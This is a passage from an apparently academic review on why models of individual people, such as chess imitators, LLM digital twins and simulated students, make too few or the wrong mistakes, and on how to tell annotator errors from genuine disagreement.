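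Scattered mistakes seem to be common. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) found that models generally predict worse moves less accurately, and it suggests that bad moves are more random. In real games where only one move was safe, people blundered more often as the number of alternatives grew. At a low temperature, a network trained on human games can play better than the people it learned from, and *Transcendence* (2024) gives positions in which the low temperature steers the network away from a losing move.

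Kumar also blames training, arguing that blunders are rare and so have little weight in the loss. This is less convincing, because cross-entropy is lowest when every move has its true probability, including the rare ones. Blunders as a group are also not rare if they make up 35 per cent of moves, though each particular blunder usually is. A model can therefore give blunders the right total probability and still seldom have one as its first choice. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* uses one set of models to predict the move and another to predict whether the person will blunder.

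Some mistakes may also look more random than they are because the model lacks information. When Kumar's model was given only the board and the players' ratings, it predicted 47.6 per cent of moves. Adding the previous 20 moves raised this to 52.9 per cent, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2 per cent. A player who blunders only in the last two minutes has a regular pattern of error, but a model of that player without clock data would spread those blunders over the whole game.

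Sampling from the full range of moves brings the scattered blunders back, but for a strong player it can also add blunders that are not the player's own. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested a general model called Allie in thousands of online games. When Allie sampled moves at a temperature of 1, it played worse than the strongest opponents, and it reached their level only after the researchers added a search through future moves. This is probably because strong players calculate ahead and reject natural-looking moves that lose, while a network without search still gives those moves some probability.

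How researchers score a copy affects which of these problems they notice. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette modelled past champions in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026). They object that counting matched moves penalises natural human variation, and propose comparing distributions of behaviour instead. This could expose a copy that never makes scattered blunders.

### Copies that play each other

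In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) had copies of eight grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, play whole games against each other. The copies learned only from games against players outside this group. Hanna generated 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairings and compared them with the 1,609 games that the eight grandmasters had played among themselves.

Hanna tried two ways of making a general model personal. One replaces the player's rating with a learned vector, and the other adjusts the probabilities of the general model's five likeliest moves to suit the player. The comparison uses *total variation distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all:

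| Distance from the real games | General models | Player vectors | Adjusted moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, draws and losses | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Openings | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The clearest success was in the openings. Using the adjusted moves, Hanna checked all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight identities to the copies, and the correct assignment matched the real openings best. Part of the remaining distance comes from small samples, since each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games. Samples of those sizes would produce an average distance of about 0.32 over the 28 pairs even if the copies' choice of openings were exactly right.

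At this level, the choice of opening is mostly a matter of taste, so the match is weak evidence that the copies make the grandmasters' mistakes. They are unlikely to, because of how Hanna's system chooses moves. It takes the model's five most likely moves, and Stockfish estimates how much worse each one is than the best of the five. If a move is *x* pawns worse, the system multiplies its probability by *e*<sup>−2*x*</sup>, then rescales the five probabilities to add up to one. Before rescaling, a move that is one pawn worse therefore keeps about 14 per cent of its original weight, and one that is three pawns worse keeps about 0.25 per cent.

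Hanna had a good reason for this rule, because the general model had learned partly from much weaker players. Without a correction, the copies might have made mistakes that no grandmaster would make. But the rule depends only on how bad a move is, so it also suppresses Carlsen's own mistakes.

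## Why digital twins and simulated students make too few of the right mistakes

Hanna's system suppresses the grandmasters' mistakes by design. When a large language model plays a person, many of that person's mistakes disappear even though no one chose to remove them. The model first learns to predict text by millions of writers, and its developers then train it to give helpful and accurate answers. It ends up knowing more than almost anyone it might play, and much of that knowledge gets into its answers.

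The first step of the argument about copying, that a successful imitator reproduces the person's distribution of actions, assumed training on the person's recorded actions. Most digital twins are never trained this way. A *digital twin*, in this field, is a language model that is given extensive data about a real person and has to respond as that person would. The data usually go into the *prompt*, the text the model reads before it answers, and the model itself stays unchanged. The data can shift the model's answers, but no training step penalises an answer the person would not have given.

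### A twin made from 500 answers

Many digital twins are built from a public dataset called Twin-2K-500, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues collected from 2,058 Americans. Each person answered more than 500 questions over four rounds, which took almost two and a half hours on average. More than half of the questions were about personality. Another 85 tested cognitive abilities, and 48 came from experiments on biases in judgment. The rest covered demographics, economic preferences and prices.

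To build a twin, a program writes a prompt containing one person's earlier questions and answers, about 128,000 characters of text, followed by the new questions. The prompt therefore includes information about which reasoning problems the person got wrong and which biases they showed.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested these twins on questions that neither they nor the people they imitate had seen. In 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to misinformation, 1,784 of the original participants returned to answer the same questions as their twins. The researchers preregistered 164 outcomes, committing to them before collecting the data.

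They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth of the scale and the accuracy is .833. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the people's answers and those of their twins. For comparison, they gave the same model less information, or none:

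| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model with all 500 answers | .748 | .197 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| Model with no personal data | .734 | .080 |
| Random answers | .629 | .001 |

The full record improved accuracy by only .014 over no personal data, and its lead over the demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, with a smaller standard deviation in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the model's answer without personal data (a gap of .175) than to the person's answer (.252).

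These results came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The original GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 had the best overall results, with an accuracy of .752 and a correlation of .232.

The low correlation is only partly due to the language model. The researchers also trained a conventional machine-learning model for each outcome, using other participants' answers to the same question. Even when trained on 650 participants, these models made predictions that correlated with people's answers at less than .29, so the language model's .197 is less poor than it looks against a perfect correlation of 1. The 500 answers may contain little information about how someone will respond in these studies.

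### Why accuracy and correlation diverge

A twin can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose people's answers to a question are spread evenly across a seven-point scale. A twin that always answers 4 is off by 1.7 points on average, which gives an accuracy of .71. If each twin instead gives the answer of a random person, the twins' answers have the right spread, but they are off by 2.3 points on average and accuracy falls to .62. Dahiya (2026) also warns, in *Mind the Gaps*, that a model can score well on accuracy while losing the variation between people.

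Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores errors that shift everyone's answers equally. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins given the full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair gets the order right. The results were similar for one of the real outcomes, also about lack of control, where the full records raised the correlation from .105 to .555 but accuracy barely moved, from .892 to .907.

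A high correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' answers can hide missing mistakes. Suppose three people guess that Africa has 20, 35 and 50 countries, and their twins answer 50, 52 and 54. The correlation is perfect because both sets of answers are evenly spaced and in the same order. But the correct number is 54, so the people are off by 34, 19 and 4, while the twins are off by only 4, 2 and 0.

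### Hyper-rationality

Digital twins tend to make fewer mistakes than the people they represent. Peng and colleagues call the twins' tendency to know more and reason better *hyper-rationality*. In studies whose questions had objectively correct answers, including one about marketplace fees and surcharges, the twins showed near-perfect knowledge, while the participants did not. The twins were also more likely to choose answers that reflect good quantitative intuition.

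The twins reproduced neither of two well-known effects in how people choose between products. One is the *attraction effect*. A shopper who hesitates between a cheap, basic camera and an expensive, good one becomes more likely to buy the expensive one if the shop adds a third camera that costs as much as the expensive one but is slightly worse. The other is the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular when a more extreme alternative makes it the middle choice.

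The twins did not show the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a newly designed test, but they showed it strongly in a classic published version. Peng and colleagues think the published findings were probably in the model's training data. If so, the twins showed the bias because the literature reports that people have it, and their responses are not evidence that any of the people they imitate do.

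In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) built twins from the same dataset with six other models, including the more recent Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. They tested whether the twins reproduced 16 bias effects found in the human sample. Results varied widely by model, from 5 effects reproduced with the weakest to 11 with the best, V4-Flash.

The individual tests show how knowledge can prevent a twin from reproducing a human bias. In *anchoring*, people who first consider an arbitrary number give estimates that are too close to it. In one test, the question is how many countries there are in Africa. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max answered 54 in 99.95 per cent of cases, so the anchor could have almost no effect on their estimates.

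Another test is for *probability matching*. If a machine shows a red light 70 per cent of the time and a green one otherwise, the best strategy is to predict red every time, but many people predict red about 70 per cent of the time. In Zhang and Ma's comparison, 30 per cent of people chose the best strategy, while all the models did. In a scenario about vaccination, roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine because harm from acting seems worse to them than harm from not acting. Zhang and Ma list the twins' refusal rates for five models, and these range from 0.2 to 9.4 per cent.

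The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant is a likely cause. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes a study by Marcel Binz and colleagues that compared models from several families with people in psychological experiments. In that study, the further training consistently made the models less like people, and asking a chat model to adopt a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

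Some of the other distortions that Peng and colleagues found were in the twins' attitudes. The twins trusted other people more than their originals did and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. The originals' views on these matters can't be called mistakes, so the twins were changing opinions rather than correcting errors. Someone who wants a twin to act on their behalf may welcome better arithmetic but is less likely to welcome different opinions.

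### More favourable results

Earlier studies of twins were more encouraging. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and gave the transcripts to a language model. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that these twins scored .83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and .86 when also given survey answers. Twins given only demographic information scored .74. On economic games, which involve decisions about money, the twins scored only .66.

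These scores are ratios of the twin's accuracy to the participant's own consistency, which Park and colleagues measured by asking each participant the same questions again two weeks later. The first test of Twin-2K-500 reported its results similarly. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins in that test were 71.7 per cent accurate, which was 87.7 per cent of the human figure, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects.

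The ratio allows for slips, which no copy can be expected to predict. But an imperfect copy can score 1 or higher. For patients like the man with gout, the copy of the family doctor that always gives the diagnosis "skin infection" would score 1.10, because it agrees with her more often than she agrees with herself, even though it never diagnoses gout.

Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but the two groups calculated it differently. Park and colleagues correlated each person's answers with their twin's across all the questions. A model can do well on this measure by knowing which statements most Americans agree with. Such general knowledge helps much less on Peng and colleagues' measure, which is calculated across people for each question.

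Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results are harder to discount. They built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey, using up to about 900 answers from each person, and tested them on 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best correlation, across people for each question, was .590, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. However, the test questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, whereas Peng and colleagues tested twins on entirely new studies. People's answers about their jobs and households probably reveal a lot about their other answers on those subjects. The German results are good evidence that twins can capture how people's circumstances and attitudes differ, but they don't show whether twins capture people's errors.

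Wang and colleagues went back to the American data and reconstructed 12 behavioural studies. The twins could reproduce average effects, but they provided little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data did not reliably fix this. Wang and colleagues point out that twins can succeed at the first task and fail at the second, because shuffling their answers among the people at random would not change the average or the overall distribution. If 30 per cent of people fall for a trick question, 30 per cent of the twins might fall for it too, but they might not be the twins of the same people.

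### The typical answer in place of the person's

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) studied 14,000 people from a survey of 28 European countries. They gave a language model a profile of each person, including their country and personal values, and asked it 15 attitude questions that the person had also answered. These profiles are much less detailed than the records in Twin-2K-500.

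The profiles explained 19.2 per cent of the variation in the real people's answers, so the typical answer for someone's profile correlated with that person's actual answer at about .44 (√.192). The models' answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer, at .59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and .55 for GPT-5-mini, but they correlated with the matching individuals' answers at only .28 and .26.

Those low figures are about what one would expect from a model that is given only a profile of a person. Its answers can correlate with the person's only through the profile, so the expected correlation is the product of the other two, which gives .26 (.59 × .44) and .24 (.55 × .44).

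The models also exaggerated what the profile implies. The profile produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Two people with the same values may give quite different answers about immigration, but the models tended to answer as if values nearly determined opinion. Repeating a question did not restore the missing variety, since the differences between runs amounted to only 12 per cent of the variation among real people that the profile left unexplained.

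Suchecki and Florès compare their models to the consistent formulas of the lens model studies. Both kinds of model remove slips, so the comparison is apt in that respect. But Goldberg fitted each formula to one psychologist's ratings, so it kept that psychologist's bad weights. A language model given only a short profile has none of the person's judgments to work from, so its answers depend on its general picture of what such people think.

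### Simulated students and the competence paradox

Missing mistakes distort the results when digital twins answer a survey, and they can make a simulated student useless for teaching. A *simulated student* is a model that plays a learner so that a trainee teacher can practise on it or a company can test tutoring software. The learner usually has to hold a specified misconception, which is a settled error in the sense used here.

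A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column answers 25 to 52 − 37 (the right answer is 15). She should also answer 44 to 81 − 45 (the right answer is 36), but she should get 58 − 23 right, because it involves no borrowing. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires a simulated student to apply its misconception wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes should stem from the same gaps in knowledge throughout a conversation, and it should perform at the pupil's level on other problems.

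They use the term *competence paradox* for the difficulty of meeting these requirements with a model trained to be broadly capable. In their view, a language model cannot "unknow" how to borrow in subtraction, so its knowledge continues to shape its answers even when it plays a beginner. But a teacher who knows how to borrow can still play a pupil convincingly, and a model might too, if it can keep its knowledge out of its answers for a whole lesson.

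In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, with 3,339 utterances by the pupils. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and which misconceptions it held. The researchers chose conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile, so the study can show the direction of the departures but not how often they happen.

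In *knowledge leakage*, the pupil uses knowledge or a method that it was not supposed to have. This accounted for 66.9 per cent of the departures in a third-grade subtraction lesson, 55.4 per cent in a fifth-grade science lesson and 36.5 per cent in a first-grade addition lesson. In a further 8 to 12 per cent, the pupil showed too much awareness of its own thinking, for example by recognising its misconception. These two types together made up less than half of the departures in the addition lesson. The others included failures to show abilities in the pupil's profile, which are mistakes that this pupil should not have made.

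Xu and colleagues then reran moments when a simulated pupil running on GPT-5.3-chat had revealed too much. When the model was given only the teacher's last question, it departed from the profile in 61.7 per cent of the subtraction cases. When it was also given the earlier conversation, the figure rose to between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how the researchers presented that conversation. The choice of cases may explain some of this rise, since the same model had already gone wrong in all of them during a conversation. But most of the other models also departed least often when given a single question, so tests with isolated questions probably make simulated students look more faithful than they are.

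More capable models generally followed the profile more closely. Extra reasoning before each answer did not help, and in conversation it was associated with slightly more departures from the profile.

### Misconceptions that vanish under feedback

A pupil's misconception should also affect how she responds to teaching. The girl who answered 25 may see her mistake if the teacher explains why the digits cannot change places, but a reminder to line up the columns, which she has already done, gives her no reason to change her answer to 15.

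Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into an experiment. They told seven language models to play a student who had given a certain wrong answer to a maths problem, and then gave each one three kinds of feedback. The first addressed the misconception behind the answer, the second addressed a different misconception, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers measured how often the model switched to the correct answer, and defined a *Selective Flip Score*:

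$$\mathrm{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

Here *F_T*, *F_M* and *F_G* are the rates of switching after the relevant, irrelevant and generic feedback. A student who switches only after relevant feedback scores 1, and one who switches equally often whatever the teacher says scores 0. These are the results for four of the models on a set of arithmetic problems:

| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Relevant feedback | Irrelevant feedback | "That is wrong" | SFS |
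|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 73% | 68% | 59% | .09 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 91% | 89% | 73% | .10 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 94% | 93% | 92% | .01 |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 96% | 94% | 93% | .02 |

Most of the models dropped the error and solved the problem after any sign of disapproval. The models that could most easily solve it without help were the least selective about which feedback they responded to. This partly results from how the score works, because a model that nearly always switches to the correct answer can't switch much more often after relevant feedback.

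The experiment gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the task harder because they had to infer what the student was thinking. That doesn't seem to be the main problem, though. In a second version, the models first explained how they had reached the wrong answer. Several of the stronger ones gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, but abandoned it as soon as they received feedback.

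A realistic simulated student may also fall short of a perfect score, since real pupils who are told "that is wrong" sometimes find the mistake unaided. The experiment included no real pupils, so it does not show what score would be realistic. Still, few teachers would expect pupils with a genuine misconception to correct themselves more than 90 per cent of the time after irrelevant advice.

The finding that strong solvers are less faithful seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that capable models keep to their profiles better. The difference may be due to the instructions, since their simulated pupils had explicit profiles and a more capable model may be better at following them.

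### Training the errors in

If prompting is not enough, developers can train a model to make the mistakes, which brings it closer to behaviour cloning. Do and colleagues used another language model to generate responses by ideal students, who accept relevant feedback and resist the rest, and fine-tuned two small models on these responses. The Selective Flip Score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose by .555 on the arithmetic problems and by .250 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1's score rose by .447 and .090 on the same two sets. A model that can produce the right answer can therefore be trained to withhold it, at least over a single round of feedback.

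Training on errors can damage a model's own accuracy. A 2024 study by Shashank Sonkar and colleagues found that models trained on students' dialogue lose some of their factual knowledge and reasoning ability, an effect they named the "student data paradox". Liu, Chen and colleagues investigated how this happens in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), using a program to generate algebra problems with right and wrong solutions.

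One of their misconceptions is to multiply only the first term in a bracket. A student who does this turns 2(*x* + 4) = 14 into 2*x* + 4 = 14 and gets 5, when the answer is 3. The researchers started with three small language models that could solve at least 90 per cent of the problems, and trained each on examples of a single misconception. The models learned the error, but they also got worse at problems where it could not arise. For example, a model trained this way may fail to solve 3*x* = 12, which a real student who mishandles brackets can still solve.

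Adding correct solutions to the training examples largely solved this. One correct example for every four wrong ones was sometimes enough for a model to make the error only where it applied and solve the other problems correctly. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on ten misconceptions at once with enough examples, it learned to produce each error on request, and its accuracy when solving problems normally rose from 93 to 98 per cent. They suspect that comparing many kinds of error helps a model to separate wrong reasoning from right. A model can therefore learn many mistakes without getting worse at the subject, although learning a single mistake without any contrast can make it worse.

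To reproduce the misconceptions reliably, the models also had to be trained on the working. When training included only the final wrong answers, they did so less than 30 per cent of the time, however many examples they had. Many different errors could produce an answer of 5, and only the line 2*x* + 4 = 14 shows where this one occurs. Real school records often contain only final answers.

All of these misconceptions came from a catalogue. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to copy real individuals instead: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on records from many people in each subject, then continued the training separately on each person's own records, about 150 for a maths student.

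These small models matched the people they imitated better than GPT-5.4 did with a prompt describing the person. In chess, where models trained on a player's games can capture personal blunders, the small models predicted 51.5 per cent of moves, against 23.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. Their advantage outside chess was small. In maths, they chose the same answer as the student 63.8 per cent of the time, against 61.2 per cent for GPT-5.4. In English, they scored .562 against .514 on a measure of how closely the errors in an essay resemble the learner's. The chess and maths figures combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many of the mistakes the models reproduced.

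Yang and colleagues also measured how often simulated students accept a tutor's guidance, which was about nine times out of ten in chess and maths. But this score counts every switch to the correct answer as a success, without comparing it with what the real student did after the same guidance. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance after the fact. Do and colleagues would ask whether the simulated students also gave up their errors after bad advice.

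### Too few mistakes, and the wrong ones

A model that imitates a person can make too few mistakes or the wrong ones, and these failures call for different remedies. Suppose a family doctor makes 20 mistakes in 100 files, and her clinic builds two copies of her from a language model. The first copy has more medical knowledge than she does, so it makes only 4 mistakes, all of which she also makes. The clinic then instructs the second copy to be wrong as often as she is. It makes 20 mistakes, but it has no information about where hers occur, so its mistakes fall at random and only 4 of them match hers.

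| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 100 files | 4 | 20 |
| The doctor's mistakes that it reproduces | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Its mistakes that she would not make | 0 | 16 |
| Files where both are right or both are wrong | 84 | 68 |

The second copy has exactly the doctor's error rate, but it is the worse copy because it reproduces no more of her mistakes than the first does and adds 16 that she didn't make.

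The twins that knew the number of African countries and the simulated pupils that knew how to borrow failed like the first copy, by making too few mistakes. Comparing error rates is enough to detect this failure, and Do and colleagues' results suggest that training can correct it. The algebra models that could no longer solve simple equations failed like the second copy, by making the wrong mistakes. The twins that showed a default effect because the literature describes one probably failed this way too. Detecting this failure requires comparing the model with the person case by case, and correcting it requires a record of the person's own mistakes. If a medical school used the second copy to teach students to catch this doctor's errors, the students would mostly learn to look in the wrong files.

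## Telling an annotator's error from a disagreement

Whether an online comment is abusive can't be looked up or calculated, unlike the number of countries in Africa or 52 − 37. Companies and researchers put many such questions to *annotators*, people who label data for training or testing a model, and usually have several annotators label each item. If two annotators call a comment harmless and a third calls it abusive, the third may have misread it or may have a stricter idea of abuse. Someone who wants a model to imitate the third annotator will want it to keep the stricter standard, but probably not the misreading.

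### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979) studied a medical version of this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Patient records contain errors, and often nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without those answers.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes a method that assumes each item has one true label, which nobody sees. It also assumes that each annotator has a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label, and that the annotators' answers are independent of one another given the true label.

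The method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out. One step uses the current tables to estimate the true labels:

$$P(y_i=k\mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \pi_k\prod_m \theta_m(z_{im}\mid k)$$

The other uses those estimates to update the tables:

$$\theta_m(j\mid k)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,z_{im}=j}P(y_i=k\mid \text{answers})}{\sum_i P(y_i=k\mid \text{answers})}$$

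Here *y_i* is the true label of item *i*, *π_k* is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and *z_im* is annotator *m*'s answer for item *i*. The table entry *θ_m*(*j* | *k*) is the probability that annotator *m* answers *j* when the true label is *k*. The steps repeat until the estimates converge.

Weighting annotators' labels by their accuracy can work better than a majority vote. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. Two careless doctors are each right 60 per cent of the time, and a careful one is right 95 per cent of the time. When both careless doctors disagree with the careful one, the odds that she is right are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8 to 1.

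But the method has to work out who is careful from who agrees with whom, which goes wrong when a reliable person consistently dissents. Take the family doctor, who diagnoses hypertension from 130 over 80, and two colleagues who follow the European threshold of 140 over 90. All three assess the same 100 patients, and none of them makes a slip:

| Blood pressure | Patients | Family doctor | Colleague A | Colleague B |
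|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above both thresholds | 40 | Hypertension | Hypertension | Hypertension |
| Between the thresholds | 20 | Hypertension | Normal | Normal |
| Below both thresholds | 40 | Normal | Normal | Normal |

If the calculation starts from the majority labels, 40 patients have hypertension and 60 do not. The colleagues' tables then show no errors, while the family doctor's table shows 20 wrong diagnoses among the 60 patients without hypertension, a false alarm rate of 33 per cent. She gets this rate even though she applied a leading guideline consistently. With these tables, the estimated probability that any of the 20 disputed patients has hypertension is zero, so further rounds do not change the result.

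The data would also fit the opposite explanation, that she is right and each colleague misses 20 of 60 hypertensive patients, but the method assigns this a lower probability. Two independent doctors who each miss a third of such patients would both miss only about 7 of the 60. The colleagues miss the same 20 because they share a guideline, but the method counts their agreement as two independent confirmations.

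A later model called GLAD also estimates how hard each item is. In GLAD, the probability that an annotator is right is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*αβ*</sup>), where *α* is the annotator's ability and *β* is how easy the item is. GLAD can therefore attribute some disagreement to hard items, but it still assumes that every item has one right answer. That assumption fails for questions such as where to set a blood pressure threshold or whether a joke is offensive. On such questions, an annotator's "error rate" partly measures how unusual their standards are. Methods that weight demonstrators by estimated skill have the same problem.

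### How much disagreement comes from slips

If most disagreements came from slips, treating dissent as error would do little harm. Researchers can check this by asking people the same question twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a person's *primary label* as the one they would give most often if they labelled an item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question departs from the primary label with probability *p*. Two answers by the same person then differ with probability

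$$r = 2p(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

They used such estimates to remove slips from a dataset of toxic comments. Against majority labels, the best models scored .95 on the usual measure, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Against individual annotators' primary labels, even a model that always gave the majority answer would score only .73. The same correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in pictures.

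A more recent dataset allows a similar check. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1 per cent. The annotators were careful, averaging 98.3 per cent on hidden test items with clear answers. When they saw a comment again in a later batch, they gave the same label 93.4 per cent of the time, so *r* is about .066.

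If three people have the same primary label and slip at the same rate, slips will make them disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), or 1.5*r*. That is about 10 per cent of comments, well below the actual 34 per cent. The estimate is rough because it uses only 96 repeated comments, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from different standards. For example, the share of comments labelled sexist ranged from 33 to 55 per cent among the three Moroccan annotators.

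Bazaid and Zubiaga also show that models with similar scores against majority labels can make different errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored only slightly higher than smaller models trained on the Arabic comments. But GPT-5.6 Terra mostly erred by labelling too many comments sexist, often ones giving religious advice about women's dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83 to 85 per cent of the time with the two annotators who used the sexist label most, and 73 per cent of the time with the third. A single score against the majority would not show which annotator the model resembles.

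### Predicting each annotator's own label

A model can predict what each annotator would say instead of estimating one true label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels can be inconsistent, since different majorities may class one sentence as hate speech and a similar one as acceptable. The paper's model learned each annotator's labels separately, much as Guan and colleagues' network did for eye doctors, and matched or outperformed the standard models on seven subjective tasks.

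*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses models of individual annotators to let people choose whose judgment counts. The user specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, and the system draws annotators who fit, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions. Its average error in predicting individual jurors was 0.62, against 1.05 for a model trained on combined labels. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The user decides who votes and can see how each juror is likely to vote, so a dissenter can no longer be outvoted unnoticed.

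Researchers now compare such systems in the Learning with Disagreements competitions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third one, which included a task of predicting each annotator's own label. These were the best scores, where 0 would be a perfect match:

| Task | Annotators | Best system | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
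| Rating sarcasm | 872 | .156 | .239 |
| Detecting irony | 506 | .289 | .316 |
| Rating whether two questions mean the same | 4 | .080 | .362 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 4 | .124 | .345 |

The systems did much better with four annotators who had labelled everything than with hundreds who had each labelled a little. This comparison is not quite fair, because the best systems on those two tasks also had access to the annotators' written explanations.

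An annotator's past labels were usually more informative than their age, gender or nationality. The overall winner gained a lot from examples of the annotator's labels and almost nothing from demographic facts, although another team found nationality and ethnicity useful. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly suggests that much of the variation comes from how individuals respond to particular items, rather than from the annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

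*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators who tended to agree and trained a model for each group. The group models outperformed both majority labels and separate models for individuals, probably because each had more labels to learn from. But someone who wants to imitate one annotator would get a model of the whole group, including any mistakes that only the others make.

Models that predict each annotator's label separately can still fail to capture who disagrees about what. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models with a different output for each annotator. The outputs disagreed somewhat less often than the annotators did, and frequently on the wrong comments.

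### Careless labels in the record

The only answer key for a model of one annotator is that annotator's labels, so careless labels count as much as considered ones. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a project to label the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between annotators fell from 92 to 60 during the project, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Annotators had always tended to disagree about whether a text was negative or neutral, which the paper attributes to indirect criticism that falls between the two, not to error. In the later batches, however, confusion increased between all pairs of labels, which the paper attributes partly to "autopilot labelling".

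Careless annotators often have habits, so a model can learn to predict the labels they give on autopilot. If those labels were random, no model could predict them, and they would only lower the best possible score. Suppose an annotator labels 100 texts but reads only 80, clicking "neutral" on the 20 longest. Had she read those 20, she would have called 12 negative and 8 neutral. A perfect model of her considered opinions would match 88 of her labels, while a model that had also learned her shortcut would match all 100.

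Repeating the questions might not expose the shortcut, because she could make the same error again by clicking "neutral" on the same long texts. To find out whether she means a label, someone has to ask her why she chose it.

### Asking for reasons, then asking again

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, built a dataset around this idea, usually written VariErr (short for "variation versus error"). Its items are pairs of statements. Annotators decide whether the second statement follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators, master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, worked through 500 items in two rounds:

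1. Each annotator gave every item one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for each. This produced 1,933 reasons.
2. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every reason made sense for its label. They saw all the reasons for an item together, without names and with their own among them. This produced 7,732 judgments.

A label counts as an error if, in the second round, none of the annotators who gave it still approves of their own reason for it. In one item, the first statement is that some people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the presence of the Jesuits, and the second is that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert local residents. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, giving as a reason that the speaker did not understand something. That reason has nothing to do with the item and was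 perhaps meant for another. In the second round, all four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

The annotators did not approve 221 of their own 1,933 reasons, or 11 per cent. Counting each distinct label once per item gives 878 labels, of which 129 (14.7 per cent) were errors. The remaining 749 still averaged 1.5 per item, so plenty of disagreement remained after the second look. Annotators were stricter with each other than with themselves, and a majority of the other three did not approve 332 of the reasons.

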